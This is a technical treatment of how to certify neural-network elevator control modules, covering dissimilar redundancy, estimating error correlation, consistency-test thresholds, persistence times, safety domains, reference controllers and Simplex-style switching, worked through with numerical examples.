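The result supports forced diversity, which means requiring the two teams to use different methods instead of only keeping them apart. But it doesn't identify which methods have opposite weaknesses, and the possible gain is small compared with the possible loss. When p is one in 10,000, the best case lowers the joint error rate from one in 100 million to zero, while the worst case raises it to one in 10,000.

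### What each kind of dissimilarity removes

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes differences in how developers work, in the finished products and in when those products fail. Designers can mandate the first two, but only the third reduces ρ. Each choice below removes one shared cause of error but leaves others.

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | Shared cause it leaves |
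|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps or bad recordings in one dataset | Flight conditions that neither dataset covers |
| Labels or simulator | Wrong "correct answers" from one source | Aerodynamic data or simplifications common to both sources |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one type of network | Errors in the data that both networks learn from |
| Training objective | A scoring rule that tolerates rare large errors | A mistaken idea of what the aircraft should do |
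| Team | One person's slips and assumptions | Common requirements, textbooks and education |
| Software library | A bug in one library | Lower-level code that both libraries use |
| Processor | A design fault in one type of chip | Mistakes learned in training, which run the same on either chip |
| Sensors | A faulty reading from one sensor | Conditions that affect both sensors, such as ice |

Data and labels probably deserve the most effort, because a network's behaviour comes mainly from them. If both modules learn from a simulator that makes the elevator too effective at low speed, giving them different architectures won't help. The better each network fits the simulator, the more closely the two will agree on the wrong command.

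Separate sensors offer some protection even when both work properly, because they give the modules slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took programs from the Knight–Leveson study and, after each failure, reran the program with a slightly altered input. The probability that the second run also failed ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. A small change in input can therefore avoid a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of inputs, but rarely one that occurs across a wide range.

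The choice of library and processor matters partly because developers usually train a network on one platform and run it on another. Cima and colleagues warn that both platforms are often complex and have their own risks, and that the network must keep its guaranteed performance after the move. If the same tool converts both modules, one bug in it can degrade both.

Separating the teams can make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Without that communication, separate teams are more likely to implement the same mistaken requirement.

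Dissimilar modules are likely to disagree more even when both are working correctly. If developers train one module for a smooth ride and the other for tight tracking, the modules' commands may differ by 1.5° in every gust. A 1° threshold would then cause constant unnecessary fallbacks to the reference, while a wider one would let larger errors through. The most useful differences change which mistakes the modules make without changing their ordinary output much.

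### Two networks reading runway signs

The runway sign classifier of Dmitriev and colleagues is a well-documented aviation example of deliberately dissimilar networks, though it is used for perception, not control. Each network draws a box around every sign it finds and identifies the sign's type.

One network is YOLOv2, which finds and labels objects in a single pass. Dmitriev and colleagues built it in MATLAB and trained it on images from the FlightGear flight simulator. The other is Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. A different person built it in Python and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. The researchers kept the two datasets in separate repositories so that images from one couldn't end up in the other.

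This separation removes many shared causes of failure, but both datasets follow the same list of requirements. The list covers only three airports, four types of weather, and distances to the sign of 10 to 16 metres. If it omits a condition that matters, both networks will probably have had no training on it. Both also learned only from simulated images.

The monitor accepts a detection if the networks name the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. On the FlightGear test images, the average score was 0.66. Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so two boxes can pass while sharing less than a third of their combined area. They also report a standard deviation of 0.54, which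 must be an error, because scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.66 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 100% on its test set. But Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks were wrong together, so ρ cannot be calculated. The overlap scores show how often the networks agree, which is enough to predict availability but not how often they agree on a wrong answer.

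Dmitriev and colleagues assign only DAL D to each network and rely on the networks' dissimilarity to claim DAL C for the whole system. Of the 23 certification objectives that DAL C adds to DAL D, they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network models instead of the final onboard code, and justified the other five by the architecture. Those five include objectives that are hard to apply to a network, such as tracing its internal design back to requirements. Justifying them by the architecture requires the networks to fail differently, and the evidence for that is mostly that the researchers built them differently.

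The comparison would also be weaker for an elevator. Two networks that misread a sign may well name different wrong types, which the monitor would catch. Two wrong elevator commands are more likely to go unnoticed, because they pass if they are merely close to each other. In the earlier example, with a domain 10° wide and a threshold of 2°, two values picked independently at random from the domain would pass the consistency test 36% of the time.

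### Recent measurements

A search for 2025 and 2026 work found no measurements of error correlation between separately trained networks in flight control, or in any comparable task with a continuous numerical output. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) addresses correlated failures between learned models, but its stated aim is to encourage further research, not to assess real applications comprehensively.

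The closest large measurement is of programs written by AI models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing software. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

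Using a different agent for each program helped only a little. Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation for every pair in which both programs failed at least once. Of the pairs from the same agent, 34 out of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 out of 158 (55%) of the pairs from different agents. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

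Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Within each programming language, there were also exactly 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed, which suggests that voting removed the isolated failures and left the shared ones.

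*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarizes similar findings from other studies of AI-written code. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining different models lowered the correlation between failures, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If the same is true of control networks, improving both modules could make the consistency test less useful.

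The language-model results may not carry over to elevator modules, because language models from different companies learn from overlapping public text, while a manufacturer can control exactly what each elevator module learns from. The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but they don't give a value of ρ for an elevator.

### Measuring the correlation

To measure ρ for a particular pair, developers need situations that neither team used for training or tuning, along with the correct command for each. Ideally, those commands come from a source that supplied neither module's labels. Otherwise, an error in the labels would count as a correct answer.

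Agreement between the modules doesn't show that their command is correct. Knight and Leveson criticize earlier experiments that treated matching outputs as correct, because that method misses the errors that program versions share.

Developers then decide how large an error counts as wrong, run both modules on every situation and count:

- n, the number of situations;
- a, those in which module 1 is wrong;
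- b, those in which module 2 is wrong;
- c, those in which both are wrong.

With p1 = a/n and p2 = b/n, the estimate is:

ρ = (c/n − p1p2) / √[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)]

If each module is wrong in 100 of a million situations and both are wrong in ten of the million, ρ is about 0.1. If their errors were independent, we would expect only 0.01 joint errors, so even one would suggest that they are not.

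The definition of "wrong" should depend on the monitor's threshold. Suppose that errors above 4° are dangerous and the threshold is 2°. If module 1 is off by 5° and module 2 by 3.5° in the same direction, they differ by only 1.5° and the consistency test passes. Developers who count only errors above 4° as wrong would record module 2 as right and miss the event. They should therefore also count directly how often a dangerous command passes both of the monitor's checks.

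The test situations need to be separate events, not successive computing cycles. At 50 cycles per second, a ten-second gust produces 500 nearly identical test cases, and counting them as independent results would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The main difficulty is that joint errors are rare. If a million separate situations produce no joint error, the true joint rate could still be as high as 4.6 per million at 99% confidence. For the modules above, ρ could then be nearly 0.05 and the joint rate 460 times what independence would give. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing a failure probability below one in 10,000 at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 trials without a failure. By the same calculation, showing a joint rate below one in 100 million would take about 460 million trials without a joint error.

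Developers can find more errors and shared weaknesses by testing mainly in difficult situations, such as gusts near the stall, but the resulting ρ applies only to that mix of situations. It can also be misleadingly low. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, ρ is zero if every situation in the test is equally hard, however often the modules fail together. Eckhardt and Lee doubt that a single correlation coefficient can capture how joint errors vary across inputs. Joint error rates for each flight condition, weighted by how often the aircraft meets that condition, would be more informative.

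Developers can also measure how strongly the two modules' ordinary small errors correlate, since these errors are plentiful. High correlation would be an early warning that the modules have learned similar behavior, but low correlation would offer only limited reassurance, because modules that differ in calm air may still make the same large mistake in a rare situation.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom. Testing can therefore reject a pair of modules whose errors are clearly correlated, but it cannot show that ρ is close enough to zero for a catastrophic failure condition.

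## Setting the safety domain and the consistency test

Because testing cannot rule out shared errors, the monitor's settings matter a great deal. The invented elevator example used a safety domain of −4° to +6° and a threshold of 2°, with no justification for either. In a real design, engineers would derive both from what a wrong command does to the aircraft.

### Fixed limits

The simplest safety domain is a constant lower and upper limit on the command. The monitor makes two comparisons per module, and engineers can verify them by testing a few values on either side of each limit. Fixed limits catch a hardover, in which a fault drives the command rapidly to an extreme and holds it there. They miss any wrong command that falls between them, and that range can be wide because it has to include the largest command needed in any phase of flight.

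The choice of which quantity to limit also matters. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a modified NASA F-15 whose neural network added corrections to the conventional control laws. Unlike the learned modules considered here, the network kept learning in flight. It ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers worried most about a hardover.

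Their first monitor used fixed limits on the aircraft's motion, such as an angle of attack between −4° and 12°, and returned control to the conventional laws when the aircraft exceeded any of them. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because lateral acceleration stayed within its limit, although the engineers judged the response unacceptable. A limit on the command can act earlier than these motion limits, before the actuator moves and the aircraft begins to respond.

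### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how much the command can change per cycle. At 50 cycles per second, a limit of 20° per second allows 0.4° per cycle. If a module's output jumps from 1.0° to 5.5° in one cycle, the new value is within the fixed limits, but the monitor rejects it because the change exceeds the rate limit. The monitor has to compare each output with the last accepted command. If it compared the module's successive outputs with each other, it would accept 5.5° one cycle later, because the value would no longer be changing.

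A wrong command can still pass if it builds up slowly. At 15° per second, the command reaches 5.5° in 0.3 seconds and never moves more than 0.3° per cycle.

A plain rate limit also interferes with good control, because a pilot who needs a large deflection usually needs it quickly. Larson and colleagues solved this with a "floating limiter", a window of permitted values that follows the network's command but moves more slowly than the command can. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter holds it and starts a persistence counter. If the command is still at the edge when the counter runs out, the conventional laws take over. In the same simulated hardovers, this monitor kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

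A check with memory takes more work to verify, because engineers must test sequences of commands instead of single values. Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They also had to tune the window's speed carefully. They wanted a tight window when the network was first engaged, but the network needed room for large corrections once a tail surface had jammed, so they let the pitch window move at least 50 times as fast after a simulated jam as at engagement. Even so, the limiter sometimes tripped within a few cycles of engagement in the most severe simulated failures.

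### Limits that follow the flight condition

The force from a given elevator deflection grows with air density and the square of airspeed. If the structure can take at most 6° at 100 metres per second, it can take only 1.5° at 200 metres per second and the same altitude. A fixed domain wide enough for slow flight would therefore allow four times the safe deflection in fast flight.

Engineers can avoid this by storing the limits in a table that the monitor looks up by speed and altitude. Such tables grow quickly. With ten speeds, ten altitudes, five weights and four flap settings, each limit needs 2,000 entries, and engineers must also justify the values between entries. Antonakis and Kraïem (2026), in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, report that engineers in industry now analyse test data, define the limits by hand and then tune the limiters and filters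 that enforce them. The paper calls this process laborious and expensive, especially for aircraft with unconventional shapes.

Scheduled limits still pass a wrong command if it would be acceptable at the same speed in another situation. They also depend on the sensor readings used to select the table entry. If ice blocks the airspeed probe and the reading stays at 100 metres per second while the aircraft accelerates to 200, the monitor will accept a 6° command when the safe limit is 1.5°.

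### Domains computed from an aircraft model

A nose-up command of 4° may be harmless in level flight but dangerous if the nose is already rising quickly towards a stall. The safety domain therefore has to depend on the aircraft's full state, including its angle of attack and rate of rotation.

The monitor can compute a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could enter within a given time, allowing for gusts and model errors. It accepts a command only if the certified reference can still return the aircraft to safe flight from every state in that set.

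Another way is to use a barrier function, which assigns a number B to each state. According to Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, it must satisfy three conditions:

- B ≥ 0 in every state in which the system may start;
- B < 0 in every unsafe state;
- wherever B ≥ 0, the command keeps dB/dt ≥ −α(B), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

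Under the last condition, B can fall quickly while the aircraft is far from danger, but only slowly as B approaches zero, and not at all once B reaches zero. An aircraft that starts in the region where B ≥ 0 therefore stays there, and the region is called forward invariant.

For a simplified example, let x be the angle of attack in degrees, with an upper limit of 12°. Suppose that a nose-up elevator command of u degrees raises x by 2u degrees per second. With B = 12 − x and α(B) = B, we get dB/dt = −2u, and the condition becomes:

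u ≤ (12 − x)/2

At an angle of attack of 2°, the monitor accepts nose-up commands of up to 5°. At 10° it accepts up to 1°, and at 12° it accepts none.

In this example, the earlier wrong command of 5.5° would pass at an angle of attack of 1° or less, because the aircraft could still recover from it. A model-based domain blocks commands that lead to an unrecoverable state, but not wrong commands the aircraft can recover from. It also covers only the hazards in its model, so a barrier function for angle of attack does not prevent the aircraft from flying into a hillside.

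A real elevator acts on angle of attack less directly, so engineers need more elaborate barrier functions. Antonakis and Kraïem cite a study in which Autenrieb used such functions to keep a simulated missile within its limits on angle of attack, load and actuator movement. The guarantee depends on the model and the tuning being right.

Verifying a barrier function also takes a lot of computation, because the amount grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. A grid with 100 steps per quantity has 10,000 points for two quantities and a trillion for six. Henzinger and colleagues propose running the check during operation and covering only the region the system could soon reach. If the aircraft needs 1.5 seconds of warning and the monitor checks 50 times per second, each check must cover 1.54 seconds of possible flight and finish in under 0.02 seconds. They tested the method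 on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

They also note that developers often train barrier functions as neural networks. In that case, the DAL A monitor would contain a learned function. For an elevator, it may be more practical to use these methods to compute the domain on the ground and store a simplified, slightly narrower version as a table.

### Oscillations inside the domain

A command that swings between 0.5° and 1.5° five times a second stays inside the example's fixed limits, and its rate never exceeds 16° per second, so it would pass the rate limit too. It could still do harm, because spurious oscillations in a control surface can put extra load on the structure, as Goupil, Dayre and Brot write from experience at Airbus in *From theory to flight tests*.

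To detect an oscillation, the monitor needs a record of recent commands. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes combining three checks: one on the present output, one on the recent past to find oscillations, and one on the trend to predict when the output will leave its permitted range. The paper has results only for the check on the present output. The consistency test can also catch a large enough oscillation if only one module produces it.

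### Checking the inputs

The monitor can also check whether the modules' inputs fall within the conditions they were trained for. This could catch cases where both modules make the same mistake in a situation new to them and the other checks miss it.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested input monitoring in flight at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. They follow EASA in separating the conditions for the whole aircraft (its operational domain) from those for the learned component (its operational design domain). Their drone could fly at heights up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second, but they designed its network only for 20 to 50 metres and up to 10 metres per second. EASA's definition also allows the range for one input to depend on the value of another.

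The network was designed to detect people near a landing site, and the tests used mannequins instead of people. The team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the design domain, such as at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand.

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
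| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the design domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The improvement was this large partly because some of the flights were far outside the domain. Even inside the domain, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so an acceptable input does not guarantee a correct output. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot.

Checking each input separately can miss unusual combinations. In level flight, slow aircraft need a high angle of attack and fast ones a low angle, so the two quantities are strongly negatively correlated. If the correlation is −0.9 and both are two standard deviations above average, each value is fairly ordinary but the combination is very rare. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes such correlations into account. The distance for this combination is 8.9, compared with 2.1 for an equally fast aircraft with an angle of attack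 two standard deviations below average. They must choose a cutoff for this distance, and a stricter one makes the network more reliable but available less often.

Many input monitors are themselves learned. The methods that Kaakai and Raffi survey include networks that reconstruct their input and groups of networks that estimate their own uncertainty. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, examines a Boeing image classifier designed to recognize people and vehicles and report anything else as new. Boeing chose the classifier's thresholds to balance a false-alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%.

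Kouvaros and colleagues then tested whether small changes to 20 correctly classified images could change the classification, and proved that the smallest changes they tried could not. With changes 100 times larger, they found counterexamples for ten images, and the other ten tests each ran out of time after two hours. In one case, a slightly altered image of a vehicle was classified as a "new" object, which would be a nuisance trip in an aircraft.

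Simple rules are easier to verify but can raise many false alarms. Kaakai and Raffi used rules to detect blurred, dark or overexposed photographs of welds in a car-parts factory. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, the rules caught 90% to 100% of the bad images, depending on the defect, but 21% to 32% of the alarms were false. If bad inputs were rarer in flight than in that evaluation, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

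An elevator module typically takes a small set of numbers as input instead of an image, so its developers can specify the permitted ranges and combinations without training a second network. These limits would probably catch most gross departures from the training conditions, but not an isolated weakness at an ordinary speed and angle of attack.

### How far apart two healthy modules drift

Suppose each healthy module has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3°. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is:

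√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42°

A 2° threshold is then 4.7 standard deviations from zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the difference exceeds the threshold in about 2.4 out of a million samples. At 50 samples per second, or 180,000 per hour, that is about 0.4 exceedances an hour. If every exceedance triggered a fallback, the aircraft would drop its learned modules unnecessarily roughly every two hours. That is more than 400 times the reference rate for a minor failure condition, one in 1,000 hours.

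Small departures from these assumptions make the result much worse. If one module's commands are on average 0.5° higher than the other's, the expected number rises to about 37 an hour. With no offset, gusts that double both modules' errors for 1% of the time alone cause about 33 an hour. Engineers therefore need to measure the difference in rough conditions as well as calm ones.

Poor time alignment has a similar effect. If the correct command is changing at 20° per second and one module's output is 0.02 seconds older than the other's, the outputs differ by 0.4° even if each is correct for its own moment. A delay of 0.1 seconds uses up the entire 2° threshold. Engineers can timestamp each output and compare values for the same moment, but the monitor then has to wait for the slower module.

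Two modules can issue different commands that are both good. To correct the same disturbance, one might command 4.5° briefly and the other 2° for longer, and both could return the aircraft to the right attitude. The monitor would reject both commands because they differ by 2.5°. Training the modules to respond in a similar style reduces these disagreements, but may also make the modules more likely to share mistakes. Comparing short averages of the commands also helps, but delays the detection of real faults.

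Engineers of conventional systems face the same trade-off. At Airbus, Goupil and colleagues explain, the probability that a fault occurs and goes undetected must be below one in a billion per flight hour, and false alarms must be rarer than failures of the flight-control computer. One way to meet both requirements is to reduce noise in the signal being checked. The team halved the threshold of a check for jammed control surfaces by adding a filter. They tested the check's robustness on 15 A380 flights totalling 70 hours, which is too little flight time to establish a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

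### What a persistence time gains

*Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System* (Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri, 2013) describes current practice for checking aircraft sensors. With three sensors, the computer rejects one whose reading stays too far from a weighted average for a set time, called the persistence time. With only two, it discards both readings if they differ too much and keeps using the last correct value. Holding an old elevator command in the same way could soon become dangerous.

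Suppose the monitor acts only after three successive exceedances. If successive samples were independent, the probability of three in a row would be (2.4 × 10⁻⁶)³, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The aircraft would have one nuisance trip in hundreds of billions of hours, but the monitor would have to wait 0.04 seconds from the first exceedance to the third before acting.

But successive samples are not independent, because a gust that pushes the modules 2.1° apart will still be there 0.02 seconds later. Suppose that nine out of ten exceedances are followed by another. Exceedances then come in episodes that last ten samples on average, so 0.44 exceedances per hour amount to 0.044 episodes per hour. Of these, 0.9² or 81% last at least three samples, which gives 0.035 trips per hour, or one every 28 hours. Without a persistence time there would be one every 23 hours, so the delay reduces trips by only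 19%.

| Threshold | Samples over it per hour | Trips per hour, independent samples | Trips per hour, nine in ten continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0° | 3,300 | 1.1 | 270 |
| 1.5° | 73 | 0.00001 | 6 |
| 2.0° | 0.44 | almost none | 0.035 |
| 2.5° | 0.0007 | almost none | 0.00006 |

Both columns of trips assume that three successive exceedances trigger the fallback. With a 1.5° threshold, an engineer who assumed independent samples would expect one nuisance trip in about 100,000 hours but would get six an hour. With a 2.0° threshold and the same correlation in time, the monitor would need 37 successive exceedances, or about 0.7 seconds, to limit nuisance trips to one in 1,000 hours.

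An aircraft may not tolerate such a delay. An elevator moving at 40° per second can cross the whole 10° domain in 0.25 seconds. Larson and colleagues' F-15 monitor waited only 0.10 seconds in pitch and 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw. The delay did less harm there because the limiter was already holding the command at the edge of its window. A consistency test does not limit the command this way, so engineers must also decide what the elevator receives while the counter runs.

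Counting only successive exceedances can also miss an oscillating fault. Suppose one module develops a fault that makes the difference between the commands oscillate by ±3° five times a second. The difference exceeds 2° for only two or three samples at a time before falling back towards zero. If the rule requires five exceedances in a row, the counter always resets before reaching five and the monitor never acts.

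Berdjag and colleagues use a counter that does not reset. It goes up by two when a sensor clearly disagrees with the others, down by one when it clearly agrees, and stays the same in between. With the oscillating commands, this counter would keep rising until it reached its limit. In simulations with three sensors, the method detected oscillations of 0.5° to 1.0° within 0.07 to 0.63 seconds, taking longest for the smallest and slowest oscillation.

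### How the checks work together

If module 2's output is correct, the consistency test limits module 1's error to about 2°, but only the safety domain limits an error that both modules share.

Narrowing the domain reduces the harm from a shared mistake but also blocks some correct commands. Suppose the correct command varies around 1° with a standard deviation of 1.2°. A domain from −4° to +6° rejects correct commands for about a tenth of a second per hour. Narrowing it to between −2° and +4° cuts the worst shared error from 10° to 6° but rejects correct commands for about 45 seconds per hour. A scheduled or model-based domain can do better because it can be narrow in most conditions and wide only when the aircraft needs large commands, which is the main reason such a domain is worth the effort of verifying it.

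Ordinary noise also makes the threshold less sharp. If module 1 is off by exactly 2°, the difference exceeds the 2° threshold in only about half of samples. For the difference to exceed it in 99.9% of samples, module 1 has to be off by about 3.3°. Engineers must therefore set the threshold well below the largest error the aircraft can tolerate.

### An order for choosing the settings

Torens and colleagues note that ASTM F3269 gives only generic guidance on when a monitor should switch, so designers must work out the thresholds for their own aircraft. A sensible starting point is what the aircraft can withstand, because the other settings depend on it.

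1. **Find the largest output error the aircraft tolerates, and for how long.** Engineers can insert wrong commands at many points in simulated manoeuvres and record the loads and accelerations. For the F-15, the pilot allowed at most 2 g of vertical and 0.5 g of sideways acceleration from trimmed flight during a switch, and the engineers kept loads below 80% of the design limit. *Airbus Efforts Towards Advanced Fault Diagnosis for Flight Control System Actuators* similarly links structural loads to the smallest fault a system must detect and how quickly. Suppose that the elevator can be wrong by 4° for 0.25 seconds.

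2. **Set the persistence time.** If switching to the reference and moving the elevator back takes 0.15 seconds, 0.10 seconds remain for detection. That is enough for five successive samples.

3. **Set the safety domain.** As the DAL C allocation requires, it must exclude every command that could be catastrophic. Engineers can start with fixed limits and move to a more complex domain only if the fixed limits block commands the aircraft needs.

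4. **Find the range of workable thresholds.** To detect a 4° error in 99.9% of samples, the threshold must be at most 2.7°. To keep nuisance trips below one in 1,000 hours with five successive exceedances and the same correlation in time, it must be at least 2.3°. A value of 2.5° would satisfy both, but the 2° in the original example would cause too many nuisance trips.

5. **Check the settings against realistic flights.** These should include gusts, sharp manoeuvres and ordinary differences between sensors. The way the simulated aircraft is flown matters too. Larson and colleagues found that some nuisance trips disappeared when they replaced scripted stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability.

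Sometimes no threshold meets both requirements. If the test could miss only one 4° error in 100,000, the threshold would have to be about 2.0° or less, but the limit on nuisance trips would still require at least 2.3°. If each module's standard deviation were reduced from 0.3° to 0.25°, any threshold between about 1.9° and 2.4° would meet both.

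## Choosing the reference output and switching to it

The threshold and the persistence time determine when the monitor rejects a learned command. Rejecting it helps only if the replacement value is safe at that moment and stays safe for as long as the aircraft needs it. In the elevator example, we assumed a reference output of 2.0° without explaining where that number came from.

### Four possible references

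A conventional control law can run in parallel with the learned modules and compute an elevator command every cycle. Because its command adjusts to the situation, it can fly the aircraft for the rest of the flight. Purdue University's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which pairs a sophisticated new primary controller with a secondary one based on the older 747.

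A parallel law usually reads the same sensors as the modules, so a blocked airspeed probe would give all three a wrong airspeed. A cruder law needs fewer sensors. For example, a fixed ratio between stick and elevator works without airspeed, but it makes the aircraft harder to fly.

A verified lookup table stores the command for each combination of inputs. Engineers can check every entry, and the table has no internal state to prepare before a switch. It is safe only within the range it covers, and it depends on every sensor that selects an entry. The table's size limits how many inputs it can use. With 20 values per input and two bytes per entry, a table with four inputs takes up 320 kilobytes, while one with six takes up 128 megabytes.

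A reference that always outputs the same conservative value needs no sensors. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses such a reference for an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The backup turns the pump off. It cannot remove insulin already delivered, so it is safe only if the system switches to it early enough.

An elevator has no position that is safe in every condition. A deflection of 2.0° may hold the aircraft level at one speed and weight but pitch it up at another. If the reference output is a constant deflection that is slightly wrong, and the angle of attack rises by 2° per second, the angle goes from 4° to a limit of 12° in four seconds.

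Using the last accepted value as the reference takes the least computation and causes no jump when the monitor switches to it. But the value goes out of date within a fraction of a second in a sharp manoeuvre, and it may have been wrong from the start if a fault built up slowly enough to pass the checks. Held values also need careful timing, as held sensor readings on Qantas flight 72 showed in 2008.

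| Reference | When it is safe | For how long | Inputs shared with the learned modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control law | The law can still recover the aircraft | The rest of the flight | Usually the pilot's command and most sensors |
| Verified table | The flight condition lies within the table's range | As long as it stays there | Every sensor that selects an entry |
| Conservative constant | The aircraft is steady and the constant suits its speed and weight | Seconds, unless the constant ends the operation safely | None |
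| Last accepted value | The value was right and the correct command is changing slowly | A fraction of a second | All of them, through the learned output it came from |

For an elevator whose failure can be catastrophic, only the conventional law or a sufficiently complete table can serve as the lasting reference. The last accepted value is unsuitable partly because it came from modules developed to DAL C, while the reference needs DAL A. The system can still hold that value for the short time that the monitor's persistence counter runs.

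### Switching while recovery is still possible

No control law can recover an aircraft from every state. Engineers therefore need to know which states the reference can recover the aircraft from, and the monitor must switch to it before the aircraft leaves those states.

This condition comes from the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software. Its unproven "advanced" controller corresponds to the learned modules, its decision module to the monitor, and its proven "baseline" controller to the reference.

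Phan and colleagues define the condition precisely. Let f(s, u) be the state one cycle after the aircraft receives command u in state s, and let β(s) be the reference's command in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states for which:

- no state in R is unsafe;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

A command u is recoverable in state s if f(s, u) is in R. Suppose the aircraft starts in R, and in each cycle the monitor sends either a recoverable command or the reference's command. Both keep the aircraft in R, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This holds regardless of how the learned modules work.

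For a simplified elevator example, let x be the angle of attack in degrees, with a limit of 12°, and let q be the rate at which it is rising. If the reference can slow the rotation by 20° per second every second, the angle rises by another q²/40 degrees before the rotation stops. A state with rising angle of attack is therefore recoverable if:

x + q²/40 ≤ 12

At x = 11° and q = 14° per second, the aircraft is within its 12° limit and will still be within it one cycle later, at about 11.3°. But the aircraft will rotate another 4.9° before it stops, so it will exceed the limit whatever the reference does. A monitor that checked only whether the next state was safe would switch too late.

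A delay in switching shrinks the recoverable set in practice. At x = 8° and q = 10° per second, the aircraft is still recoverable, because an immediate switch would stop the rotation at 10.5°. But if a wrong command increases q by 20° per second every second and the reference takes over only after 80 milliseconds (ms), x reaches 8.9° and q reaches 11.6° per second before the switch. The angle then peaks at 12.2°, so the aircraft is no longer recoverable when the switch comes.

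The basic elevator arrangement checks only the two commands, not the aircraft's state. Designers therefore have to define the safety domain so that any command within it, including a wrong one that both modules agree on, leaves the reference enough room to recover after the full switching delay.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to test whether a command is recoverable. Engineers can shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one cycle and have the monitor switch whenever the aircraft leaves the smaller set. If the model is deterministic, the monitor can instead simulate one cycle and check that the aircraft stays in R. Or it can compute every state the aircraft could reach in one cycle and check that all of them lie in R. An aircraft in gusty air needs the first or third method, because no single simulation covers all gusts.

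Finding R is usually the hardest step. If both the aircraft model and the reference are linear, engineers can look for a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx keeps falling while the reference is in control, where x now lists all the deviations from steady flight. If every state with V ≤ 1 lies within the aircraft's limits, that region is recoverable, because V cannot rise above 1 after the switch. According to the Purdue slides, this design step became systematic through progress in linear matrix inequalities, a class of optimization problems that computers can solve efficiently. The method also works for systems that can be approximated piece by piece with linear equations.

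*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses barrier functions to find the recoverable region for systems that also switch between modes. Either way, the region is only as accurate as the model. Ice on the wing or a damaged tail changes how the aircraft responds, so a state that was recoverable in the model may not be recoverable in flight. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this with a backup controller designed to tolerate both physical and software failures. It also adds a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from its model and can trigger a switch even inside the usual envelope.

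### Checking the backup in flight

Classical Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe throughout R. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes that requirement. Its method, Black-Box Simplex, checks a specific escape plan in every cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands to follow it.
3. The decision module predicts what would happen if the system carried out the command and then the sequence. Both pass if the system stays safe throughout and the sequence is "permanently safe", meaning that the system remains safe indefinitely afterwards.
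4. If they pass, the decision module sends the advanced command and stores the sequence. If they fail, it sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

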